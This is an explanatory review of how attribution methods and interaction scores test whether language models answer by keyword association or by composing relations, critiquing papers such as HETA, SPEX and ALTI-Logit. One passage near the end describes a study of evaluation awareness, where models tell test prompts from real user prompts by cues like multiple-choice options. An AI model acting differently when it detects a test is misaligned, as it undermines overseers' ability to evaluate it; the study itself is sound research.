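The plain gradient does distinguish these three models, because its values are 0, 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients fail at this task because they also depend on what the model does far from the input, as completeness requires.

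The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range under test. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that have the specified behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

It follows that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee better than random guessing about whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore. A zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, nor does a large score prove that a small change to the feature would change the output. The result equally undermines confident claims that a language model ignores "not" and that it relies on "Colosseum".

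However, the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. Training might produce only models for which they are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived cases. For curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a, they show that the score and the slope differ in sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time under a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

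Tokens also fit the assumptions imperfectly. Token vectors can vary continuously, but replacing "sued" with "paid" is a single jump. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete features with more than a few possible values. When a token can only be present or absent, the problem does not arise for a one-token prompt, because completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing the token. It does arise once there is a second token, as the "not" and "amphibian" example shows.

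### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility result concerns retraining the same kind of model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it ranks every feature without ties). Completeness here is unrelated to whether scores add up to a total.

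The core of the proof takes four lines. If two features carry much the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run can produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to reverse between the two models, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of them or rank the features as equal. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

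Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio. If the model is trained 20 times, SHAP may rank income first in about half the runs. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings of this kind. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

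Words are often correlated too. A text that mentions the Colosseum is likely to mention Rome, so two language models trained from different random starting points could rely on different words for the same answer. The theorem therefore matters to anyone who generalizes from one model's keyword ranking to language models in general, especially since few people could afford to train a large model 25 times. But it concerns overall rankings across retrained models, so it isn't an objection to a heatmap for a single fixed model and prompt.

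Caraker and colleagues also say that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem proves completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong, since integrated gradients has both properties. The theorem is about what users can infer from scores with both properties.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. To check for a spurious feature, the user tries n random values of it within the chosen range and looks for a change in the output. This test produces no false alarms. If L is the steepest slope that the model can have, its sensitivity is

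1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

When L is 1, five queries are enough to detect a change of 0.01 over a range of 0.05 with 92 percent sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of over 90 percent.

Questions about keyword association can be much narrower. The test with the farmer and the plumber, including a passive version of each sentence, takes four runs and no attribution method. Unlike a heatmap, it directly tests whether the model's answer depends on who did what, though it doesn't show which tokens the model used or how it combined them.

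### Adding curvature to token scores

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) keep one score per token but try to improve it by including second derivatives, which measure how slopes change. The full table of second derivatives is called the Hessian. Some of its entries record how the slope for a token changes as that token changes, while others reflect interactions by recording how it changes as a different token changes.

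With the weights that Pramanik and colleagues used in their experiments, the score is

HETA score of token i = Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ).

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention-weighted information that flows through the layers to the final position. Sᵢ is the overall size of the second derivatives for token i. Iᵢ is a form of erasure that measures how much masking token i changes the model's next-token probabilities.

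Whether Sᵢ detects interactions depends on which second derivatives it includes, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text uses only the second derivatives for the token alone, while the appendix uses those for all pairs. In the conjunctive model x₁x₂, the second derivative for x₁ alone is 0, and the one for x₁ and x₂ together is 1. In the additive model, all the second derivatives are 0. The main text's version of Sᵢ is therefore 0 for both models. The appendix's version distinguishes them, but it sums over all the other tokens, so it doesn't identify which tokens interact.

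Pramanik and colleagues justify using the Hessian with a function that stays at 0 until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2 and then rises in a straight line. At (0, 0) its gradient is zero, although a large enough increase in x₁ would change the output. But the second derivatives are also zero there, so the Hessian also misses this dependence. They also show that HETA scores approximately add up to the total change in the output if interactions between tokens are small. This assumption excludes the large interactions that matter for composition.

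Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA over nine other methods on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For one measure, they perturbed the input according to the scores and recorded how the output shifted. On passages where a distant word such as "Japan" helps predict "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J, and the next best method scored 2.05.

Another test is harder to interpret. Its input combined part of a story with a science passage that contained the answer to a question. The result was the relevant evidence's share of the total score minus the story's share. By this definition it can't exceed 1, but the paper reports 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for the runner-up on GPT-J, so the figures must come from some other calculation. A method could also do well on this test by highlighting the words that the passage shares with the question, so the test doesn't show that HETA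 can detect composition.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA also takes more time and memory than simpler methods and becomes less efficient on long texts. They approximated the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens by default. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

### Scoring combinations of tokens

Interaction scores abandon the restriction to one number per token. For tokens i and j in a longer prompt, the researcher chooses a set T of other tokens to keep and computes

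F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T).

Shapley interaction indices average this quantity over different sets T, much as Shapley values average over orders, and they extend to groups of three or more tokens. They are hard to compute because there are so many groups. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods could handle only about 20 inputs.

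Their own method, SPEX, handles about 1,000. They introduce it with a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which hides the double negative. SPEX assigns the positive effect to the pair.

SPEX expresses the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of tokens. Let tᵢ be 1 if token i is present and −1 if it is masked. The two models from the start of this section then become

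- Additive: F = ½ + ¼t₁ + ¼t₂
- Conjunctive: F = ¼ + ¼t₁ + ¼t₂ + ¼t₁t₂

The single-token terms are identical, and the interaction appears in the additional term t₁t₂. A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible terms, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which tokens to mask, and can find the few large terms without trying every group of tokens.

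Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question sets with longer texts. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and addition. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masking up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input separately. On HotpotQA, it also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than the other methods that score interactions did. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three marked sentences.

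This is some evidence against the simplest version of keyword association, in which each piece of the input contributes independently. Llama-3.2-3B, the model for the question-answering tasks, seems to have needed certain sentences together. But the units in HotpotQA were whole sentences, so the result can't show how the model combined the words within them.

The main obstacle is the number of model runs required. SPEX needs about 20,000 to explain one output for an input with 100 parts, according to an estimate in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a successor method based on a pattern in the interactions. In the two tasks examined, when a group of tokens had one of the largest interaction terms, the smaller groups formed by dropping one token also had large terms more than 80 percent of the time. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX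 masks the input at random, trains a set of trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It predicted the effects of masking roughly 15 to 25 percent better than single-input scores did, and removing the inputs it identified as influential changed the output over 20 percent more. It still needs many runs. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for an input with n parts, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a passage of 256 words, while erasing each word once would take 257. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that even integrated gradients, which needs far fewer passes, takes a prohibitive amount of computation for models with a trillion parameters.

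### What an interaction would prove

An interaction between tokens is not by itself evidence of compositional inference. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words, and SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, the interaction reflects an association with a familiar combination of words, and the model missed the one relation that mattered, the direction of the trolley.

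Other interactions occur only because a word is split into several tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes scores for pairs of tokens in prompts to the language model Gemma 3. For a cooking prompt, the single-token scores were highest for "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while high-scoring pairs included "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". For a medical prompt, one of the top pairs was "class" and "ify", the two halves of "classify".

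The measured interaction between two keywords also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its logit for the first minus its logit for the second is −6 with neither keyword present, −2 with only one and 2 with both. Each keyword adds 4, so the interaction is zero on this scale. The probabilities of the first answer are about 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, which give an interaction of 0.64. The logarithms of those probabilities give an interaction of about −1.9. Kang and colleagues used a measure based on log-probabilities for HotpotQA and DROP, so some of the interactions they found there could come from the scale.

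Masking leaves the remaining tokens in their original order, so a strong interaction among "farmer", "sued" and "plumber" could come from a model that works out who sued whom, or from one that responds to the same words in any order. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to contrast "plumber" with "farmer" as the answer and compute the interaction again for "The plumber sued the farmer". If the model tracks the roles, the interaction should now favour "farmer". The passive version of each sentence would also have to give the same result as the active one.

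## Which tokens score highest, and whether they are mere associates of the answer

Keyword association is a claim about which words drive a model's answer and also about how often those words occur with that answer in ordinary text. Attribution scores address only the first part, so testing the claim also takes a measure of co-occurrence. The usual one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

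PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose "wedding" is 1 in every 10,000 words, "groom" is 1 in 100,000, and "wedding groom" is 1 in every 10 million pairs of neighbouring words (invented figures). If the two words occurred independently, the pair would be 1 in a billion. It is 100 times as common as that, so its PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts.

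If a model answers by keyword association, its high-scoring tokens should have high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the answer. But high PMI doesn't show that the model answers this way, because a compositional model also needs words such as "sued", which has a high PMI with "defendant".

### Masked words and missing facts

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) gives a simple form of the associative hypothesis, in which a model names whatever occurs most often with the subject, regardless of how the question is phrased. In the training data it examined, Chicago occurs most often with Barack Obama, so such a model would answer "Chicago" even if asked where Obama was born.

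Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, compared co-occurrence with erasure scores directly. They used eight models of the BERT type, which fill in a blank by reading the text on both sides of it. One of their Wikipedia sentences gives the dates of Columbus's birth and death and calls him an Italian explorer. The blank is the date of death, which stands between "died" and "was". They masked two of the remaining words at a time, chosen in one of four ways:

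- the words that determine the fact, "Columbus" and "died"
- the nearest words, "died" and "was"
- the words with the highest PMI, "Columbus" and "explorer"
- random words.

Li and colleagues scored each prediction as 1 if the correct answer ranked first, ½ if it ranked second, and so on, with 0 for anything below 100th place. For BERT-base, masking the nearest words lowered this score by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.18 for the high-PMI words, 0.16 for the determining words and 0.11 for random ones. They concluded that the models rely on the wrong associations.

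The comparison between co-occurrence and knowledge is closer than this conclusion suggests. The gap between high-PMI and determining words is 0.02 for BERT-base, although it is 0.10 for SpanBERT-large. The groups also overlap, since "Columbus" belongs to two of them and "died" to another two. The nearest words indicate what kind of expression belongs in the blank, so masking them would hurt the performance of even a model that had learned the date.

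Their second result fits the compositional account better. They asked the models for the same facts in several phrasings, and the models did better on facts where they had depended more on the determining words. The models did worse where they had depended more on the nearest words, and dependence on high-PMI words made little difference.

### Dividing the logits among the input tokens

For models that write from left to right, the main study of this kind is the one by Oh and William Schuler, whose token-wise decomposition splits the logits into one share per input token:

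z = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ + b.

Here z is the list of logits for every possible next token, and z_k is the part that comes from the k-th token of the text. The remainder, b, comes from constants that the model adds at each layer, which belong to no particular token.

To find the shares, Oh and Schuler keep a separate vector for each input token at every position and carry these vectors through the network:

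1. At the start, each position contains only its own token's vector.
2. The model rescales the vector at each position before using it. Each share gets the scaling factor that the model computed for the whole vector.
3. Attention heads copy the shares from earlier positions, using the attention weights that the model computed for the full text.
4. Each layer also has a feedforward network, whose neurons respond to their input along a curve. Oh and Schuler replace the curve with its tangent line at the actual input and pass every share through that line.

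Every step is now linear, so the shares add up exactly to the model's real logits. The score of a token is the fall in log-probability when its share is subtracted:

ΔLP of token k = log₂ P(next word, from z) − log₂ P(next word, from z − z_k).

A score of 1 means that subtracting the share halves the probability. Suppose the only possible next words are "groom", with a logit of 4, and "dentist", with a logit of 2. The probability of "groom" is then 0.88. If "wedding" contributes 3 to the logit of "groom" and nothing to that of "dentist", subtracting its share lowers the logit of "groom" to 1 and the probability to 0.27. "Wedding" therefore scores log₂(0.88 / 0.27), or about 1.7.

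ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms across roughly 190 million pairs of tokens. Oh and Schuler take this to mean that their measure captures something new. But it also means that another method could give the highest scores to different words in the same text, so their findings about high-scoring words may not hold for other heatmaps.

### What predicts a high score

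Oh and Schuler computed ΔLP for OPT-125M on English news, broadcasts, telephone conversations, weblogs and Bible passages that annotators had marked for grammatical structure and coreference. For each predicted word they kept only the highest-scoring word before it, which left 162,882 pairs.

They then fitted a regression to predict the size of this top score, starting with three background variables: the position of the predicted word, its distance from the high-scoring word, and its log-probability. They added four more predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit. Two were versions of PMI, one for neighbouring words and one for words in the same document. The other two indicated whether the two words stood in a direct grammatical relation and whether they belonged to expressions that refer to the same thing.

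| Predictor | Gain in fit, added in turn | Gain in fit, added alone | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, neighbouring words | 6,151 | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| PMI, same document | 3,195 | 5,076 | 1.29 |
| Grammatical relation | 1,982 | 3,860 | 1.06 |
| Coreference | 26 | 239 | 0.12 |

The gains are in log-likelihood, and each coefficient is the change in score for a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor. The first column is the basis for concluding that the model relies primarily on collocation, such as "wedding" predicting "groom" and "medical" predicting "hospital".

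Grammar looks more important in the other two columns. On its own, the grammatical predictor improves the fit 63 percent as much as the best PMI measure does. It loses about half of this gain when it is added third, because grammatically related words also tend to occur together and the earlier predictors already account for the overlap. In the final regression, its coefficient is not much smaller than those of the two PMI measures.

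Coreference does poorly in every column, but it can only matter when both words refer to the same thing. Probably few pairs do, so coreference could be decisive for those pairs and still add little to the overall fit.

The regression is also limited because it includes only the top-scoring word for each prediction. It explains why some of these words score higher than others, but doesn't directly explain why "wedding" outscored the other words in its sentence. Among the top-scoring words, those further from the predicted word had higher scores, so the model was not just continuing familiar two-word phrases.

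### Grammatical relations and pronouns

In a second test, Oh and Schuler used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each word with n grammatical partners earlier in its sentence, they picked the n earlier words with the highest ΔLP and counted how many were partners. Overall, 56.2 percent were, compared with 29.2 percent of randomly chosen earlier words.

| Relation | High-scoring words (%) | Random words (%) | Average PMI, neighbouring words |
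|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.6 | 36.0 | 4.36 |
| Parts of a compound | 80.4 | 39.6 | 4.97 |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4 | 22.0 | 0.91 |
| Subject and verb | 61.2 | 39.8 | 1.38 |
| Noun and modifying noun | 53.8 | 26.1 | −0.41 |
| Determiner and noun | 52.0 | 36.5 | 1.51 |

The two relations with by far the highest PMI also have the highest precision, so Oh and Schuler suggest that a model's apparent sensitivity to grammar may be an effect of collocation. They note that verbs and their direct objects are an exception, with high precision but low PMI. Nouns and the nouns that modify them also fit this explanation poorly, because they are next to each other less often than chance predicts, yet precision is about twice the random figure. But these pairs have a positive PMI within documents (1.84), so a broader kind of association could still explain them.

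The coreference results are more favourable to the associative reading. For each expression that referred back to something, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring earlier word belonged to a previous mention of the same thing. It did for 26.6 percent of personal pronouns, fewer than the 36.8 percent they got by choosing the most recent pronoun. For singular proper nouns the figure was 61.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the equivalent rule. Much of this success seems to come from copying, because 69 percent of these proper nouns repeated a word from an earlier mention.

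But ΔLP isn't contrastive, which matters for pronouns. In "Mary said that she", the word "Mary" favours "she" over "he", while "said that" makes a pronoun likely. A model could use "Mary" correctly to choose the gender, and "said" could still score higher. The low precision for pronouns shows that the antecedent is often not the largest influence on the pronoun's total probability, but it doesn't show whether the model resolves the reference correctly.

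### Influence that the decomposition leaves out

The shares add up exactly, but Oh and Schuler hold the attention weights and the slopes at their full-text values, so subtracting a word's share is not the same as removing the word. Like DePass, their method gives too little credit to a word that mainly directs attention.

Suppose an attention head puts 90 percent of its weight on "plumber" when "sued" is present and 50 percent when it is absent. If full attention to "plumber" would add 4 to the logit for "plumber", the head adds 3.6 with "sued" and 2 without it, so the presence of "sued" adds 1.6. Because the decomposition holds the weight fixed at 90 percent, it attributes all 3.6 to "plumber" and none to "sued", even though "sued" increased that weight.

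Fixed slopes can hide a word's effect in a similar way. For example, a neuron might respond to "amphibian" unless "not" is also present, with the output max(0, amphibian − 2 × not), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. When both are present, the output and its slope are 0, so neither word gets any credit through this neuron, even though deleting "not" would raise its output to 1.

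In both examples, the word missing credit acts by changing the effect of another word, which is how relations usually contribute to a compositional inference. How much this distorts the results for OPT-125M is unknown, because such a small model may do little of this kind of computation.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that methods that divide up a logit commonly hold attention weights fixed, and they describe one alternative, AttnLRP. When a head multiplies an attention weight by the information it copies, AttnLRP gives half the credit to the copied information and half to the weight, then passes the weight's half back to the vectors that determined it. "Sued" could then receive some credit for directing attention to "plumber". But the equal split is a convention, and the credit no longer adds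 up exactly. Repeating the regression with AttnLRP scores would show how much the result depends on freezing the weights.

### Grammar as the deciding evidence

Attribution methods that freeze attention weights can still detect grammatical relationships. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) presented in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, also freezes them, yet it often gave high scores to the grammatically decisive word. The models they tested included OPT-125M.

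ALTI-Logit first measures how much the vector at each position adds to the logit in each layer. It then divides that amount among the input tokens according to their share of the vector. For example, if "upon" makes up half of a vector that adds 10 and a quarter of another that adds 4, it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

Ferrando and colleagues differ from Oh and Schuler mainly in asking why a model preferred one word to a specific alternative. They used contrastive scores on sentences where a known word settles the choice. For example, when GPT-2 Small chose "has" over "have", the highest score went to "report", the subject of the verb. Some of the sentences contain another noun that takes the other verb form, so a model that matched the verb to any nearby noun would often fail. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version of it consistently ranked the deciding word higher than gradient and erasure methods did.

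An attribution that matches a grammar rule is only plausible unless the model really uses the rule. The models generally chose the correct form, and when they didn't, the deciding word tended to have contributed less, which suggests that they often do use it. But gradient norms, input times gradient and erasure all failed to pick out "report" in the example above, and they disagreed with one another. Someone who had only one of those heatmaps could have concluded that the model was ignoring the subject.

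These results are compatible with Oh and Schuler's. A small model can predict most words of a news article from its topic and still use the subject to choose between "has" and "have". Most next-word predictions, such as "hospital" after "medical", don't require inference. A regression over ordinary text therefore measures what a model does most of the time, and may be weak evidence of how it answers questions that can't be answered from the topic. Verb agreement also doesn't establish compositional inference in the full sense, because finding the subject of a verb is much easier than combining two facts to reach a third.

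### Frequent continuations in written-out reasoning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, made the comparison on reasoning problems instead of ordinary text. They studied the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training text is openly available, so they could count how often words occurred together in it. The model wrote out a chain of thought before each answer.

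Their method, STIM, takes the 20 most likely tokens at a given point and compares the model's probabilities with frequencies from the training text. Each score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. There are three scores, each using a different part of the context:

- The local score takes the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs in the training text together with the token the model wrote. It counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows that run.
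- The long-range score uses an erasure-type attribution method to find the five most influential tokens in the question, then counts how often each candidate occurs with them.
- The mid-range score does the same for the model's own earlier output. It uses the shortest opening stretch of that output that is enough to make the model produce the token.

This design combines attribution with an independent measure of association, which a heatmap alone does not provide. In one case, the model was asked to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. "Appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the training text, so the model may have written a familiar number instead of its count.

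Li and colleagues used four tasks: word problems, bare formulas, counting items in a list, and capitalizing titles. Each task had an ordinary version and an altered one with rarer inputs or an unusual format. To find the source of errors, they sampled 200 wrong answers per task and version. They used a verifier model to find the first faulty step in each answer and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. They then attributed each wrong token to whichever of the three scores was highest.

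| Task | Version | Correct answers (%) | Wrong tokens: local highest (%) | Wrong tokens: question highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Ordinary | 82.0 | 67.3 | 20.0 |
| | Altered | 25.6 | 47.4 | 22.7 |
| Formulas | Ordinary | 89.8 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| | Altered | 39.3 | 44.3 | 30.4 |
| Counting | Ordinary | 43.1 | 52.0 | 27.2 |
| | Altered | 19.2 | 66.3 | 13.0 |
| Capitalization | Ordinary | 26.7 | 64.7 | 21.2 |
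| | Altered | 53.1 | 64.9 | 16.6 |

The altered word problems are harder than the originals, so the fall from 82.0 to 25.6 percent is weaker evidence of memorization than it appears. The altered problems include decimals, larger numbers and binary arithmetic. In one, 10 CDs at $15 each with 40 percent off became 1010 CDs at $1111 each with 101000 percent off. Most people who can solve the first version would also make more mistakes on the second.

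Capitalization showed the opposite pattern. When the model reasoned step by step, it did better on the altered task, capitalizing only the last word of a title, than on ordinary title capitalization. When it answered directly, it got 87.5 percent of the ordinary titles right and 47.8 percent of the altered ones. Recall of familiar titles may have helped it only when it did not have to work through them step by step.

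Li and colleagues conclude that immediately preceding tokens are the main driver of errors, accounting for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens. But they base this on which of three correlations is highest, which is weak evidence that those tokens cause the errors. The three scores may not be on the same scale, because the local score comes from exact phrases and the other two come from looser co-occurrence. One score also has to be highest even when all three are low. And a competent model should usually prefer common continuations to rare ones, because it writes normal English.

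A fairer test compares the scores of correct and incorrect steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the highest of the three scores averaged 0.39 for correct steps and 0.36 for incorrect steps on ordinary problems. On altered problems, the averages were 0.44 and 0.47. The reversal fits the idea that memorized patterns help with familiar problems and mislead on unfamiliar ones, but the differences are small.

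The scores contain some information about errors. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens 31 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a random token. For word problems, the figures were 46 and 16 percent.

Even if one accepts the attribution of errors, most errors don't fit keyword association with the question. The local score covers the words just before the error, which the model usually wrote itself. Words in the question had the highest score for only 13 to 30 percent of wrong tokens.

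### Typical words and the relation they suggest

Popovič and Färber found much weaker links between token scores and typical vocabulary. Their four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, filled in blanks in sentences such as one describing a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and mother of Tiger Shroff. The probe was used to identify which of 16 relations connected the two people or things, based on the activity of the model's attention heads just before it produced the second name. In this example, the correct relation was "child".

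The probe adds up weighted features, each a single number from one attention head's output. A head's output is itself a sum of what it copied from each position, so the probe's decision can be divided among the tokens:

TokenScore of token j = Σ w_m × x_m(j), summed over all features m.

Here x_m(j) is the part of feature m that came from position j, and w_m is the feature's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations.

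In a sentence about a bridge over a river, the word "crosses", which states the relation "crosses", scored high, but so did "bridge", which only tends to accompany it. To see how common high scores for such associated words were, Popovič and Färber measured how typical each word was of each relation in the probe's training examples. The average rank correlation between this measure and TokenScore was 0.095 to 0.115, depending on the model. They counted an error as strongly aligned with typical vocabulary if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive score fell on typical words. Only 5.3 to 7.7 percent of errors met both criteria.

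The small sample behind the measure of typical vocabulary weakens the low correlation as evidence against association. The measure came from five examples per relation, so it would have missed many words that go with a relation, and such noise pushes a correlation towards zero. Typical words also received 47 to 49 percent of the positive score, but whether that share is high depends on how many of the words in each prompt counted as typical.

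Assigning scores to positions is also a problem because, by the middle layers, the vector at "bridge" contains information from earlier words, possibly including "crosses" if that word came first. A high score for "bridge" could then reflect the relation that "crosses" expresses.

Popovič and Färber's result therefore doesn't contradict Oh and Schuler's. Popovič and Färber's concerns the decision of a separately trained probe and words typical of a relation, while Oh and Schuler's concerns the model's own prediction and words that co-occur with the next word. A probe could identify "child" from the structure of the sentence while the model predicted "Tiger Shroff" because the name often occurs near "Jackie Shroff".

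### Concentrated scores in recent studies

Two studies from 2026 infer shallow processing from how scores or attention concentrate on a few parts of the input, but neither measures co-occurrence.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked how models recognize that a prompt comes from a test rather than a real user. They had Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium classify prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and applied integrated gradients to the difference between the logits for the two words. They used a baseline of zero vectors and 50 points along the path, and discarded the scores of the instructions around each prompt.

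The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium. In Mini, multiple-choice markers and sterile, exam-like phrasing scored high. Singh and Chaudhary infer that the smaller model matches patterns without understanding that it is being tested, while the larger one uses more of the context.

The high-scoring tokens make the first half of this inference reasonable, but the concentration of scores on a few tokens adds little support. Singh and Chaudhary's 300 prompts came in contrasting versions. In one pair, a tutoring-app developer asks for the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards, and the test version gives the same problem with four lettered options. The options are good evidence of a test, and an expert asked to sort these prompts would look at them too. The size comparison uses only two models,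 which may differ in more than size. Scores spread over more tokens are not evidence of reasoning either, since a model could add up weak associations from every word in the prompt.

The second study is about questions that come with the facts needed to answer them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films, each with a list of up to 20 short facts such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They defined Structural Shortcut Reliance, or SSR, as

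SSR = attention to the core facts − attention to the rest of the input,

averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens. The core facts are those on the shortest path from the subject of the question to the correct answer. SSR is a difference between attention weights, so it is not an attribution score and doesn't show what influenced the output.

Wrong answers had higher SSR on average. The difference was statistically significant (t = −3.31), but with 5,000 questions even a tiny difference can be significant. The correlation between SSR and wrong answers was only 0.05 in magnitude, which corresponds to about 0.25% of the variation. Used alone to detect wrong answers, SSR scored 0.55 for Llama 2 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance.

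The name "shortcut" also seems wrong for the simplest questions. A careful reader asked when *Conspiracy* came out should concentrate on the core fact, which is the one that gives the release year. Li and colleagues grouped the answers by SSR and by how closely the model's internal vectors aligned with the supplied facts. The error rate was highest, at 22.2 percent, for answers with low SSR and poor alignment, and was 10.9 percent for answers with high SSR and equally poor alignment.

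Results on questions that require two linked facts fit the shortcut interpretation better. When alignment was poor, the error rate was 54.4 percent with high SSR and 18.4 percent with low SSR. Average SSR was 0.79 for wrong answers and 0.70 for right ones. But the core facts in these questions include both steps of the reasoning, so a wrong answer with high SSR means the model attended to the facts it needed and still failed to combine them. That would be a failure of composition, but not necessarily keyword association. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and suggest that interventions could clarify the cause.

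## Tests that delete, replace or disguise the keywords

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a few keywords by changing the question. If it does, the answer should stay the same when all the other words change, and it should go wrong when descriptions replace the keywords. Mudrakarta and colleagues, whose image system gave the same answer about "symmetrical" and "spherical" bricks, used integrated gradients to predict which changes would matter and then tested the predictions.

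### Edits chosen with attribution scores

"Did the Model Understand the Question?" listed the words that most often had the highest attribution score in a question, then deleted every other word from the validation questions and remeasured a visual question answering system's accuracy. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original 61.1 percent accuracy.

This makes "color" sound more important than it was, because the system kept 44.3 percent of its accuracy even with an empty question. That means it answered about 27 percent of questions correctly without seeing them, and the threshold for "color" was only about 31 percent. Much of the accuracy that survived must have come from the image and from answers that are often right whatever the question.

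In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that usually received low attribution, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The system kept its answer for 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret when the new question makes no sense. A person who had to name the colour of the tweet in a photograph of a yellow flower might also say "yellow".

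Their prefix test is more convincing because it has a control. They put empty phrases made of high-scoring words in front of every question. Accuracy fell from 61.1 percent to 35.5 percent with "in not a lot of words", 32.5 percent with "in not many words" and 31.7 percent with "what is the answer to". The combined figure for the three phrases was 19 percent, which appears to count a question as correct only if the system got it right with every phrase. For three phrases made of low-scoring words, the combined figure was 46.9 percent. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the low-scoring phrase "answer this for me" has four words, as does "in not many words", but left accuracy at 49.8 percent. The high-scoring words had an unusual influence on the system.

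The second system answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as taking a maximum or selecting the first row. Four empty phrases, added before or after the question, lowered its accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 percent, while control phrases lowered it to 27.1 percent. Deleting function words such as "at" and "the" lowered it to 28.5 percent, and reordering the rows of the tables lowered it to 23 percent. The question "which nation earned the most gold medals?" shows why row order mattered. The word "gold" led the system to select the first row, which was right only because the table listed the nations in order of medals.

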